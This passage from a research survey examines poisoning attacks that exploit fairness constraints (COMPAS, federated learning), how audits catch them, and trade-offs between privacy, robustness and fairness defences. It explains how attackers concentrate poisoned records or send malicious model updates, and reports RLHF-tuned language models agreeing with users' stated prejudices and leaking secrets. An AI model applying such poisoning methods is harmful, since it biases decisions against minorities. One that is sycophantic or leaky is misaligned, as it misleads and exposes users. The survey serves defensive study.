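| 0 points | 87.4 | 71.6 | 7 | 53 |

Poisoning lowered accuracy by 6 points in the unconstrained model and by 20 points in the model with a 1-point limit. Every constrained model also ended up with a wider gap than the unconstrained one, and the gap was widest under the strictest limit. When the attacker could also flip labels, accuracy fell slightly further, to 84.8 per cent without a limit and 70.1 per cent with the strictest one, but the gaps hardly changed.

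This happens because of how equalized odds weights the records. It sorts people into four cells, by group and true outcome, and compares error rates between cells. In the COMPAS training data, the smallest cell had about 150 of the 2,100 clean records. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* reports that the most effective attack put most of its roughly 210 poisoned records in that cell. The poisoned records are less than a tenth of all the data, so a model that only minimises its average loss can ignore them. The unconstrained models did, and misclassified nearly all of them.

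If all 210 are in the smallest cell, however, they make up more than half of it. A model that ignores them has a very high error rate in that cell, and the constraint doesn't allow one group's error rate to be high while the other's is low. The model must fit the poisoned records at the expense of the clean ones or make more errors in the other group. The constrained models did both. They lost more accuracy on the larger group than on the smaller, and those with the 1-point limit got about 20 per cent of the poisoned records right.

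New applicants do not resemble the poisoned examples, so error rates that are equal across groups on the poisoned data are no longer equal for new applicants. "More discriminatory" here means a wider gap between the groups' error rates, which does not necessarily disadvantage the minority.

The experiment probably makes the contrast sharper than it would be in practice. A model trained on all of COMPAS reaches only 66.6 per cent accuracy, so the researchers set aside the 40 per cent of records that were hardest to classify and let the attacker draw on them. But when they added hard records at random, the model with the 1-point limit was still 88.2 per cent accurate and had a gap of 13 points, so most of the damage came from the attacker's choice of records.

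The effect was weaker on the Adult dataset. Adversarial sampling barely affected the unconstrained model, but the accuracy of the model with the strictest constraint fell from 92.7 to 90.1 per cent and its gap widened from 3 to 19 points. With flipped labels, that model's accuracy fell to 81.1 per cent, about the same as always predicting the more common answer, while the unconstrained model's accuracy was still 89.3 per cent.

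*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021), a direct reply, criticises the method behind these results as heuristic. The method estimates how much one record would widen the gap by assuming that all the poison the attacker may add consists of copies of that record. The paper argues that such shortcuts make it hard to produce effective poison, and it extends the attack to three definitions of group fairness and to poison with altered features. If the criticism is right, the 2020 figures understate the danger.

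Those figures come from one type of model, one definition of fairness and two datasets. The mechanism suggests that demographic parity would be less vulnerable, because it compares whole groups. The smaller group made up 40 per cent of the COMPAS training data, so 210 poisoned records would be a small minority of that group's records. Better training methods may reduce the damage, but lower bounds for fair learning from corrupted data limit how much they can help.

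### One dishonest party among many

In federated learning, several parties train copies of a shared model on records they keep private, then send the results to a server, which combines them. A dishonest party can send any model it likes, so it doesn't need to create poisoned records.

*EAB-FL* (2024) describes an attack by a small fraction of the parties, whose models overfit the privileged group and lose accuracy on the targeted one. The attack alters parameters that the model hardly needs, so overall accuracy barely changes.

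*PFAttack* (Gao, Wang and Zhao, 2024) attacked systems that already had a fairness mechanism. The attacker retrains the shared model to relearn the bias that the mechanism removed. The resulting model differs only slightly from the original, and it got past three server rules designed to withstand malicious contributions. The attack worked on four fair training systems. This result is weaker than the one on COMPAS, where the fairness requirement itself increased the damage.

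*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest party can bias the shared model. The attacker trained its copy of the model to violate demographic parity or equalized odds as much as possible, and the shared model's bias rose by up to 90 per cent while its overall accuracy held. If the 90 per cent is a relative increase, it would widen the lender's gap from 15 points to 28.5. The attack worked even when all the parties had similar data, so a server cannot rely on the attacker's data looking unusual.

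*Fairis* reports that FairFed, an earlier fairness-aware rule, failed to contain this attack. *Fairis* weights contributions by their bias but guarantees every party some weight, including a dishonest one. As of August 2026, it also reported that nobody had tested *EAB-FL* or the attack by Kasyap and colleagues against a rule of its kind.

### What an audit can catch

Cinà and colleagues point out that an accuracy test can miss an attack on fairness. An audit that compares approval rates by group is more likely to detect one. If 2,000 test applications include 100 from the minority, the minority's measured approval rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a fall from 45 to 25 per cent would be clear. But an attacker who flipped only 25 labels would lower the rate to 40 per cent, and the audit could not reliably detect that change with a sample of this size.

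The test records must be ones the attacker cannot alter. If the lender sets aside part of the poisoned data for testing, the false refusals in the test data will match the model's. An audit on the training data is even less useful for a model trained under a fairness constraint. The COMPAS model with the 1-point limit could pass such an audit and still have a 37-point gap on new people.

The auditor also has to know which groups to compare. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a diverse, carefully annotated test set, but acknowledge that it helps only if its makers anticipate the groups under attack. An audit by sex and an audit by race could both miss an attack on Black women with a particular level of education. Checking every combination is hardly practical. Rose and colleagues formed 4,338 subgroups of the Adult dataset by combining up to three characteristics. Tests with a 5 per cent false-alarm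 rate would flag more than 200 of these by chance, and many would have too few test records to measure.

Filtering the training data gives uneven protection. Jagielski and colleagues tried TRIM, which repeatedly drops the records that the model fits worst. It eliminated a 48-point loss of accuracy for one subgroup, but for another the loss rose from 24 to 26 points. In one test, a filter designed to find backdoors removed every poisoned record, but it also discarded a lot of clean data. The subgroup still lost 18.8 points, compared with 22.2 without the filter.

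An investigator cannot tell from the gap alone who caused it. If prejudiced loan officers had refused the same 100 minority applicants, the training labels and the model would be the same as after the attack. The investigator therefore needs to know where the records came from. Besides logs of who changed the data, Cinà and colleagues recommend varying when and where the data are collected. A log might show that one account altered all 100 labels in a week. The lender could then restore the original labels, retrain the model and see whether the gap narrows.

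Checking labels against the original files would expose flipped labels but not adversarial sampling, which uses only genuine records and skews their mix. To detect that skew, the lender would have to compare each supplier's files with a random sample of that supplier's customers. A comparison with the general population could wrongly flag an honest broker whose customers are unusual. Historical discrimination can also skew the mix in the same way as an attack.

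The lender needs to investigate before it chooses a remedy. A fairness constraint is a reasonable response to ordinary bias, but if someone has poisoned the smallest cell, the constraint gives the poisoned records more influence over the model.

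## How defending one property can weaken another

An unintended interaction occurs when a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. For example, a fairness constraint can give poisoned records more influence. A lender that tests a defence only against the risk it was built for can confirm that it works without finding out how it affects other risks.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that two things lie behind most of these interactions, overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it does better on its training data than on new data. Overfitting is an average over a whole dataset, while memorization concerns a single record:

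memorization of record i = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained with record i] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, trained without it].

Suppose the lender trains its model many times, sometimes without one borrower's record. If 95 per cent of the models trained on her record classify her correctly, and only 40 per cent of the others do, her record has a memorisation score of 0.55, the difference between the two rates. A model can memorise a few unusual borrowers and barely overfit, because overfitting is averaged over all borrowers. Most defences change training, which changes how much the model overfits and whom it memorises.

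### Predicting an interaction

Duddu and colleagues break the two causes down into ten factors. Three describe the data: the number of records, the number of fields in each, and the length of the tail of rare cases. Four describe the trained model: its capacity (roughly, how many parameters it has), how far the training records lie from its decision boundary, how smooth its loss is, and whether it relies on patterns that still hold when the data change. The last three measure how differently a model behaves across datasets, across groups of people, and from one copy of the model to another.

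As with pairs of attackers, the prediction depends on factors that affect both the defence and the risk. The defence should increase the risk if both rise with a factor, and reduce it if one rises while the other falls. The table applies this rule to membership inference and adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case altered inputs.

| Factor | With stronger adversarial training | When the factor rises, membership inference gets | Predicted effect on membership inference |
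|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training records | Rises | Harder | Harder |
| Length of the tail | Falls | Easier | Harder |
| Reliance on stable patterns | Rises | Harder | Harder |
| Distance from the boundary | Rises | Harder | Harder |
| Difference in behaviour between training records and others | Rises | Easier | Easier |
| Capacity | Rises | Easier | Easier |

Experiments show that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, but four of the six factors give the wrong prediction. The method still gets it right because it lets an expert decide which factor dominates, and inference attacks mainly exploit differences in the model's behaviour. Its predictions therefore depend heavily on that expert's judgement. The method agrees with most of the published results that Duddu and colleagues surveyed, but they drew the factors from the same literature.

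New predictions are a better test. The survey lists 14 combinations that nobody had studied. Duddu and colleagues used US census records to test the two for which they already had code.

They first predicted that fairness training would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from the model's output, because such attacks exploit differences between groups and fairness training shrinks those differences. With ten fields per record, fairness training raised the attacker's average error from 0.85 to 0.95, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 84 to 78 per cent. With 20 or 30 fields it made almost no difference, which they had also expected, because a record with many fields is hard to reconstruct anyway.

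Duddu and colleagues also predicted that explanations, which score how much each field contributed to a decision, would help property inference. A lender might release them so that people can check for bias. In the experiment, an attacker used explanations to tell whether women made up 50 or 10 per cent of the training data, a test in which guessing would be right half the time. Across three explanation methods, the attacker was right 65 to 81 per cent of the time when the model used 15 fields, and 50 to 60 per cent when it used 35. Larger networks also leaked more than small ones. These results show that explanations do leak information, but Duddu and colleagues did not check whether they reveal more than the model's ordinary answers.

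Two successes are a small sample, and in 2025 Waheed and colleagues still found no comprehensive evaluation of the factors. *Landseer* (2026) has since tested 700 combinations of 35 techniques, partly to replicate earlier findings.

### Adversarial training and privacy

Adversarial training is meant to make a model give the same answer everywhere within a small distance of any input, but it can enforce this only around the training examples. Each training record therefore affects the model's behaviour across the neighbourhood around it, and an attacker can look for these neighbourhoods to infer which records were used in training.

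In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs using Mądry and colleagues' defence against adversarial examples. Under attack, the network classified 96 per cent of its training photographs correctly but only 47 per cent of new ones. To test whether a photograph was in the training data, they altered it adversarially and checked whether the network was still confident of the right answer. When half the photographs came from the training data, this test was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best test on an ordinary network. All six defences they tried made membership inference easier, including three designed to certify robustness.

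These figures overstate how reliable the attack would be if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose that one candidate in ten was, and that the attacker errs at the same rate on members and non-members. An attacker who identifies someone as a member would then be right 26 per cent of the time for the robust network and 13 per cent for the ordinary one. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) retested a leading attack with a similarly low share of members, on models trained to avoid overfitting, and found it less effective and less reliable than earlier work had suggested. That result does not settle how much adversarial training adds to the risk under those conditions. More training data should help, since it reduces the overfitting behind the leak, according to a proof cited by Duddu and colleagues. Strobel and Shokri concluded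 in 2022 that nobody knew whether the conflict was fundamental or a fault of existing methods.

In a model inversion attack, someone uses a model to reconstruct images that resemble its training data, such as the faces it recognises. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) finds that recent defences against this attack work by making the model rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that a tiny alteration to the image can change. People can't recognise anything in these patterns, so the attacker can reconstruct little from them, but relying on them also makes the model easier to fool.

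*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses exceptions to this theory. Adversarially trained models leak far less than expected given their robustness, and two recent defences seem to provide privacy without the predicted loss of robustness. But a measured leak is only a lower bound, because a stronger attack may extract more. The paper concludes that attacks adapted to their target extend the trade-off.

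A lender could instead seek robustness by keeping many models of nearly equal accuracy and switching to another when an attacker finds a weakness in the current one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, using small decision trees, which classify people through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They proved that the information one tree holds about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of end points times the logarithm of the number of fields. A small tree is therefore fairly private, though easy to fool. On the COMPAS records, more diverse collections of trees were more accurate under attack, but also let someone who could see all the trees reconstruct the training data more accurately.

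### Adversarial training and unequal accuracy

Adversarial training also reduces accuracy more for some classes of input than for others. Duddu and colleagues report that the gap between classes widens as the model trains against larger alterations. In the studies they cite, dataset size and network design made no difference.

A simplified version of the lender's model shows how this can happen. It scores each applicant and approves those above a cut-off. In the majority group, people who would repay score 10 and people who would default score 0. In the minority group, the scores are 6 and 4 because the recorded fields describe its members less well. A cut-off of 5 classifies everyone correctly.

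Now suppose the lender trains the model to withstand applicants who can shift their score by 2 points. With the cut-off at 5, a shift that size can put every minority applicant on the wrong side. Lowering the cut-off to 3 protects those who would repay, but the model then approves every minority applicant who would default, even those who don't alter their scores. If 60 per cent of the minority would repay, 3 is still the best cut-off against the attack. Accuracy on unaltered minority applications falls from 100 to 60 per cent, while accuracy for the majority stays at 100 per cent.

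Most of the evidence, however, is about classes of object in photographs, and the results may not carry over to groups of people. In Rivas and Frank's census models, for instance, training against evasion barely changed the gap between men and women on unaltered data. Duddu and colleagues say their prediction rule cannot cover discrimination caused by adversarial training or differential privacy, because its "tail" refers to rare classes, and people in a rare class need not belong to a minority.

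### Differential privacy and small groups

At each training step, the usual algorithm for differential privacy computes how each record would move the network's parameters, shortens any movement that exceeds a set length, sums the movements, and adds random noise to the total.

The same noise does more harm to a small group. Suppose a step uses all 10,000 of the lender's records, each record moves the parameters by the maximum length of 1, and the noise has a typical size of 50. If the records in each group move the parameters in a common direction, the majority's combined movement is 9,500, or 190 times the noise, while the minority's is 500, or ten times the noise. Shortening the movements makes this worse, because the longest ones come from records that the model fits badly, and those records often belong to small groups.

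Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that differential privacy reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Strobel and Shokri attribute this to memorization, because a model with few examples of a group has to rely on individual records, and differential privacy prevents it from doing so. According to Duddu and colleagues, the disparity grows as ε shrinks and varies with the network's design. They also cite evidence that records from rare classes get poorer privacy protection in practice, so a small group can lose more accuracy and gain less privacy.

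Evidence is mixed on whether differential privacy also makes evasion easier. Private training can leave training records closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller alteration can change the model's answer. Some privately trained models look robust only because they defeat attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, but other attacks still succeed. However, Bu and Zhang showed in 2023 that private training with suitable settings can produce robust models.

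### Fairness constraints and membership inference

A model can meet a fairness constraint by learning better rules for a disadvantaged group or by memorising its members. Chang and Shokri found in 2021 that memorisation creates a privacy risk. Strobel and Shokri reproduced their result with a decision tree trained on law school admissions. As the permitted gap between groups shrank, an attacker could more reliably tell which qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group were in the training data. The tree was ten levels deep, so it could have up to 1,024 end points, enough to give some individuals their own branch. The more biased the original model was, the more privacy this group lost when the model was made fair.

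Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, got the opposite result with neural networks that make yes-or-no judgements about photographs of faces, such as whether someone is smiling. They tested five fairness methods on three datasets and trained more than 400 models. Existing membership inference attacks and attempts to infer a hidden attribute, such as sex, were less successful against the fair models. Fairness training had made the networks less confident about most of their training data and removed some information about sex from their internal features.

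The conflict reappeared when the attacker could compare a fair model with the biased one it replaced. Correcting the bias changed the scores of training records differently from those of other records, and Tian and colleagues designed attacks that exploit the difference. A lender that corrected its model after an audit could become vulnerable to these attacks if somebody had saved the old model's scores.

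The two studies may be consistent even for the older attacks. Tian and colleagues trained on nine majority photographs for each minority one, and most records became harder to identify. The minority's records could still have become easier to identify, which is the effect Chang and Shokri measured. The 2025 result therefore gives a minority little assurance without separate figures for each group.

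### Outlier removal

A lender worried about poisoning may delete records that look unusual. Such filters usually define what is normal using all the data, most of which comes from the majority group.

Suppose borrowers in the majority have average debts of $40,000 and those in the minority $60,000. Debts in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $8,000. The overall average is $41,000 and the overall standard deviation is about $9,100. A filter that deletes every record more than three standard deviations from the average removes about 75 of the 500 minority records and about 7 of the 9,500 majority ones. All the deleted records may be genuine. The model then learns about the minority from 425 people, none of whom has debts above about $68,000.

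Collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the filter applies the same standard to new records. Duddu and colleagues cite a study in which larger datasets led to more minority records being classed as outliers, which worsened the bias.

Deleting outliers from the training data doesn't protect privacy, even though the most unusual records are the easiest to identify by membership inference. Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that a model retrained without those records memorises others instead, exposing people who had been relatively safe.

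### Language models

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models more helpful and less harmful. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured how this training affected five properties in four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the preferences with one of two standard methods, using about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset.

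| Property | Test | Average change after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Recognising actions that are morally wrong | 31 per cent better |
| Toxicity | Completing sentences that invite offensive text | Negligible |
| Stereotypes | Agreeing with biased statements about groups | 150 per cent worse |
| Truthfulness | Choosing true answers to questions | 25 per cent worse |
| Privacy | Revealing a secret told earlier in the conversation | 12 per cent worse |

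These are relative changes. For instance, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 57 per cent to about 39 per cent, while agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40 per cent to more than 80 per cent.

The training stage in which the models imitated preferred answers caused most of the increase in stereotypes and most of the loss of truthfulness. Li and colleagues suspect that it taught the models to agree with users, including users who state a prejudice. The stage in which the models learned from comparisons caused most of the privacy loss, perhaps by making them more likely to comply with the latest request. The effects of the stages on toxicity roughly cancelled out. The preferred answers still contained some offensive text, which the models copied, but the rejected answers contained more, so the comparisons taught the models to avoid it.

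Memorising training data doesn't explain the privacy result, because the secret was in the conversation and the model had never trained on it. Duddu and colleagues say there may be causes they have not identified, and a learned habit of compliance seems to be one. The models are also small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models, but they used a general-purpose dataset and note that some developers add data or rules aimed at safety.

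*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 language models, each defended against a particular risk, with the original models on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. The defences included preference tuning, differential privacy, direct edits to a model's parameters, and unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge. Of 166 effects on risks that the defence did not target, 128 (77 per cent) were statistically significant, and most of those were increases in risk. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

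Fairness defences mostly made privacy worse, in line with Chang and Shokri's finding for decision trees. Privacy defences had mixed effects on fairness, so the unequal effect of differential privacy on different groups in classifiers doesn't hold for every privacy defence in language models. The results also depended on the test, because some models looked safer when the researchers asked directly for private information but leaked more under attacks designed to extract it.

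Meng and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In several models they identified neurons, small units of the network, that affected the targeted risk and another risk in opposite directions. They froze these neurons' parameters and repeated the defence training. In five cases this offset between 35 and 196 per cent of the increase in the other risk, and the defence still met its original target. A figure above 100 per cent means the other risk ended up lower than before the defence. The researchers picked these five cases because they showed the conflict, so the result may not be typical.

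### When one defence helps another property

A defence can also protect a property it was not designed for. Demographic parity makes it harder to infer someone's group from the model's decision. Before any correction, the lender approves 60 per cent of the majority and 45 per cent of the minority, who make up 5 per cent of applicants. By Bayes' rule, a refused applicant has a 6.7 per cent chance of belonging to the minority, and an approved applicant 3.8 per cent. With equal approval rates, the chance is 5 per cent either way, so an attacker learns nothing about the group from the decision. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof and experiments that confirm this protection. They also cite an attack that infers the group from a fair model when the attacker knows exactly how the lender made it fair.

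Differential privacy should also weaken poisoning, because it limits each record's influence, but the measured benefit is less clear. Duddu and colleagues report that the benefit may come from particular settings for the noise and the length limit, and they call for more research into the cause.

Differential privacy can even promote fairness if it hides the personal details that bias a decision. In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models choose which of two staff members, whose offices were equally far away, a robot should bring a document to. The models consistently chose Mary, described as 55 and American, over Tom, described as 25 and Asian, so Mary got all the work. The researchers then randomised the names, ages and origins before the model saw them, using a privacy budget ε, where a lower ε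 means stronger privacy. As ε fell, the choices became more even.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on unfairness, which they measure as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' expected workloads. This measure cannot exceed ε plus a term that depends on the task. Training with differential privacy does not guarantee such a limit, because it hides whether a person's record was used but does not prevent the model from treating groups differently. The proof assumes that the other information is independent of the sensitive attributes, which would be false if a postcode revealed an applicant's group. The researchers suggest removing such correlations first, and acknowledge that hiding an attribute does harm when the decision properly depends on it, as some medical decisions do.

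### Whether causal models soften the conflicts

Binkyte and colleagues argue that the properties conflict largely because defences suppress patterns indiscriminately. A fairness penalty, for instance, removes every difference in predictions between groups, including differences that have a good medical reason. Choosing what to hide therefore requires knowing which information should affect a decision. Binkyte and colleagues propose drawing a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and blocking only the harmful paths.

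The researchers' example simulates 6,000 patients, and a model predicts which of them will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects readmission partly through laboratory results, which the researchers accept as a legitimate reason for predictions to differ. Age also acts through type of insurance, which they consider unfair, and directly, which they also disallow. Each hospital has its own policies, which affect readmission, and its own measurement quirks, which only appear informative.

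They compared five models. The first used all the recorded patient data without any protection. The second added privacy noise to every field, which lowered accuracy but still let an attacker infer a patient's insurance, because laboratory results and insurance both depend on age. The third added a fairness penalty, which suppressed the legitimate effect of age along with the unfair effects and made the model rely more on the measurement quirks. The fourth used only the laboratory results and the hospital, the inputs selected using the causal graph, and scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The fifth did not use the full graph. It trained on data from several simulated hospitals and on copies of records altered to show different insurance, and it predicted best for a hospital absent from its training data.

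Binkyte and colleagues present this as an illustration, and several features of the design favour the causal model. The researchers wrote the equations that generated the patients, so the causal graph was certain to be correct. Fairness and privacy both depended on insurance, so removing that one field improved both. The explainability score measured reliance on approved fields, and the causal model used only those fields. It was also the only model given each patient's hospital directly, which may explain its higher accuracy. The researchers measured robustness as performance at a new hospital and did not attack the models or poison their data.

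With real data, someone has to supply the graph. Experts may disagree about it, and algorithms that infer graphs from data need assumptions that are hard to check. If the lender wrongly decides that postcode affects repayment only through income, it will keep an unfair path or block a legitimate one. A partial graph or training on varied data can still help, but if all the data share the same bias, the model will learn it as if it were a stable cause. An attacker who poisons the records may also be able to alter the graph that an algorithm infers from them.

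Even with a correct graph, a causal model may reduce one privacy risk while increasing another. Tople and colleagues (2020), cited by Binkyte and colleagues, found that causal models resist membership inference better and need less noise for the same privacy guarantee. But Duddu and colleagues report that relying on stable patterns makes property inference easier, because those patterns can coincide with the statistic the attacker wants. A causal model could therefore protect individual borrowers better while revealing more about the lender's borrowers as a whole.

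## What has been proved about guaranteeing the properties together

When two defences conflict, only a proof about every possible method can settle whether a better defence would avoid the conflict. Researchers have such proofs for several pairs of properties, mostly for tasks simpler than training a network, such as estimating an average. The proofs confirm some of the conflicts, but they also show that privacy and resistance to poisoning can support each other.

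### From one changed record to many

Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, while a poisoner changes k of them. Picture a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k that starts with the clean data, ends with the poisoned data and changes one record at each step. Each step multiplies the probability of any set of results O by at most e^ε. With δ = 0, the whole chain therefore gives

Pr[M(D_k) ∈ O] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ O].

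Researchers call this group privacy. Suppose an attacker poisons 100 of the lender's 10,000 records to get a model that approves a certain application, and training on clean data would produce such a model 1 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.01 the factor is e^1, so the attacker's chance rises to at most 2.7 per cent. With ε = 1 the factor is e^100, a 44-digit number, so the formula gives no useful limit, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

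A positive δ weakens the guarantee further, because each poisoned record adds δ and each later record multiplies that addition by e^ε. For k poisoned records, the total addition is δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). If δ is 1 in 100,000 and there are 100 poisoned records, the total is a harmless 0.17 percentage points at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 it exceeds 100 percentage points, which voids the guarantee.

The lender would lose a lot of accuracy at ε = 0.01. A standard way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which is 100 people here. In a minority of 500, an error of that size shifts the published approval rate by 20 percentage points. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a method that barely reacts to 100 records does so whether they are true or false.

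Group privacy also quantifies how much protection weakens for someone who appears in several records. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) criticise language models that protect each word separately with ε of 3 or more. If someone repeats a secret in five emails, the simple bound at ε = 3 becomes e^15, a factor of more than 3 million. More careful accounting gives a smaller factor, but it still grows quickly with repetition.

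### When privacy brings robustness

Multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by a large factor does little harm if that probability was small enough to begin with. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) made this into a general theorem in *Privacy Induces Robustness*. The theorem allows any definition of a good result, such as an estimate within a certain distance of the truth, and a method fails when its result is not good. If a private method with δ = 0 fails on clean data with probability β, then after k changes to the data it fails with probability at most e^(kε)·β. This bound is at most the square root of β as long as k is no more than ln(1/β)/(2ε).

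For example, a method with ε = 0.1 that fails once in a million runs on clean data will fail at most once in a thousand runs after an attacker changes 69 records. With ε = 1, the same limit is guaranteed only for up to six changed records.

A method can withstand a fixed share of poisoned records, such as 1 per cent, as the dataset grows only if its failure probability shrinks exponentially with the number of records. If δ is positive, it must also be exponentially small, far below the usual choices. Programmers normally make a randomised method more reliable by running it several times, but each run weakens the privacy guarantee, and ten runs at ε = 0.1 can add up to ε = 1.

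Georgiev and Hopkins point out that the best private methods for many statistical problems reach very low failure probabilities in subtler ways, and so are robust without further work. They compare methods for estimating an average with only s nonzero entries. One needs data in proportion to s² + log(1/β), where β is the probability of failure, and another needs data in proportion to s² · log(1/β). Only the first is automatically robust, because it can make β much smaller without much more data.

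The theorem also turns limits on robust methods into limits on private ones. Suppose a statistician has d measurements per person and wants to test whether they are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The number of people needed is ordinarily proportional to d, but it is proportional to d² when a fixed share of the data is corrupted. Any private method reliable enough to be automatically robust therefore also needs a number proportional to d². With 1,000 measurements, that is roughly a thousand times as many people.

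### Methods that are both private and robust

Robustness and privacy remain distinct properties. Kamath (2025) explains in the survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that a robust estimator's answer must stay close to the truth when a fixed share of the data is changed, provided the rest is well behaved. A private estimator must keep the probabilities of all its answers nearly the same when any one record changes, whatever the dataset. For instance, the median income of the lender's borrowers hardly moves if an attacker replaces 1 per cent of the records, but publishing it may reveal one borrower's exact income.

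Liu, Kong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust and differentially private mean estimation* that privacy does not guarantee robustness when each record contains many numbers, even though no single record can move a private estimate far. Suppose each record contains 10,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical record then lies about 100 (the square root of 10,000) from the average. An attacker can put 1 per cent of the records at that same distance, all in one direction. None of them looks unusual, but together they shift the average by 1, whereas a good robust method would keep the error to roughly 0.02.

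The poisoned records do stand out as a group, because they raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 100. A robust method can find the direction in which the data vary most, remove records far out along it, and repeat until no direction stands out. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either took time that grew exponentially with the number of dimensions or allowed errors that grew with that number. Researchers then found a fast method whose error from poisoning does not depend on the number of dimensions.

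Such filtering is hard to make private, because changing one record can change which others the filter removes. PRIME, a method by Liu and colleagues, keeps the filtered set secret and releases only noisy versions of its average and its most variable direction. PRIME is fast, but the amount of data it needs for privacy grows with d^1.5 instead of d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 dimensions, that is 100 times as much. Liu and colleagues also designed an exponential-time method that avoids this increase, which shows that adding robustness to privacy need not require noticeably more data. *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions* (Liu, Kong and Oh, 2021) extended the slow approach to other standard tasks, including linear regression, and again added robustness without requiring extra data.

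Kamath describes a later method that is fast, robust and private with δ = 0. For data whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, its error is at most about

√(d/n) + √(d/(nε)) + √(ln(1/β)/(nε)) + √η,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of records, β the probability of failure and η the poisoned share. Since ε and η never appear in the same term, stronger privacy does not make the poison more harmful.

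Two groups proved the converse of Georgiev and Hopkins' theorem at about the same time, one of them in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*. They showed how to turn a robust estimator into a private one without knowing how it works. For each candidate answer, the method counts how many records would have to change before the robust estimator gave something close to it. It then chooses an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2). Changing one record alters any count by at most one, so the choice is differentially private.

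Suppose the lender wants to publish a typical income, chosen from 1,000 candidate values, and an attacker would have to change at least 100 records to make the robust estimate badly wrong. With ε = 0.5, each bad value has at most e^−25 times the weight of the robust estimate, so the chance of publishing any of them is at most about 1 in 70 million. With ε = 0.1, the ratio is only e^−5, and 1,000 bad values could together outweigh the robust estimate. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the method needs far more data in high dimensions. Computing the counts is also usually too slow to be practical.

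### Fair learning from corrupted records

Adding fairness makes the limits harsher. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider an attacker who gains control of each training record with probability α, knows the training method and the whole dataset, and can replace the controlled records with anything. Let p be the minority's share of the population. They proved that for some sets of candidate models, every training method has a weak spot. There is a population and an attack for which, at least half the time, the approval gap exceeds that of the best candidate by

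α / (2p(1 − p)(1 − α))

or more, up to a maximum of 100 percentage points. The model also makes about α more errors than it should. Collecting more data does not help if the attacker still controls the same share.

They also proved that a simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It chooses the model with the lowest weighted sum of error and gap on the corrupted data. The table compares the two results for α = 1 per cent. Its last column gives the guarantee's allowance for the gap, assuming unlimited data.

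| Minority's share of the population | Extra gap that no method can rule out | Extra gap that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2.0 points | 23 points |
| 20 per cent | 3.2 points | 52 points |
| 5 per cent | 10.6 points | No useful limit |
| 1 per cent | 51 points | No useful limit |

The minority group makes up 5 per cent of the lender's records, so a method that is optimal up to a constant factor still provides no guarantee in this case.

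The damage grows as the group shrinks because it depends on the fraction of that group's records that are poisoned. Konstantinov and Lampert's attacker cannot choose which 100 of the lender's records to replace, so about 95 of them will come from the majority. But the attacker can replace all 100 with records of invented minority borrowers, which then make up about a sixth of the minority's records.

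The proof uses two populations that the attacker can make indistinguishable. Suppose bakers and drivers each make up about 0.5 per cent of applicants. In one population, the bakers belong to the minority and repay, while the drivers belong to the majority and default. In the other, the two occupations are swapped. Everyone else is the same in both. For each genuine record of a baker or driver, the attacker adds an invented one with the occupation swapped, so the training data look the same in either case. It is then impossible for any method to determine whether to approve the bakers or the drivers. Choosing wrongly means refusing the only minority applicants who would repay, which widens the gap.

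This case is extreme because all the other minority applicants default, the method has only two models to choose from, and even the right one has a gap of 89 points. If the candidate models included one that refuses everybody, the lender could always be fair by choosing it, but that model would be useless. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every set of candidate models and every population, but it doesn't show how wide the lender's own gap would become.

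In a variant of the result, the attacker leaves the model as accurate as any candidate and still widens the gap by α/(2p), or 10 points for the lender. Testing accuracy would not reveal this attack, even with unlimited clean test data.

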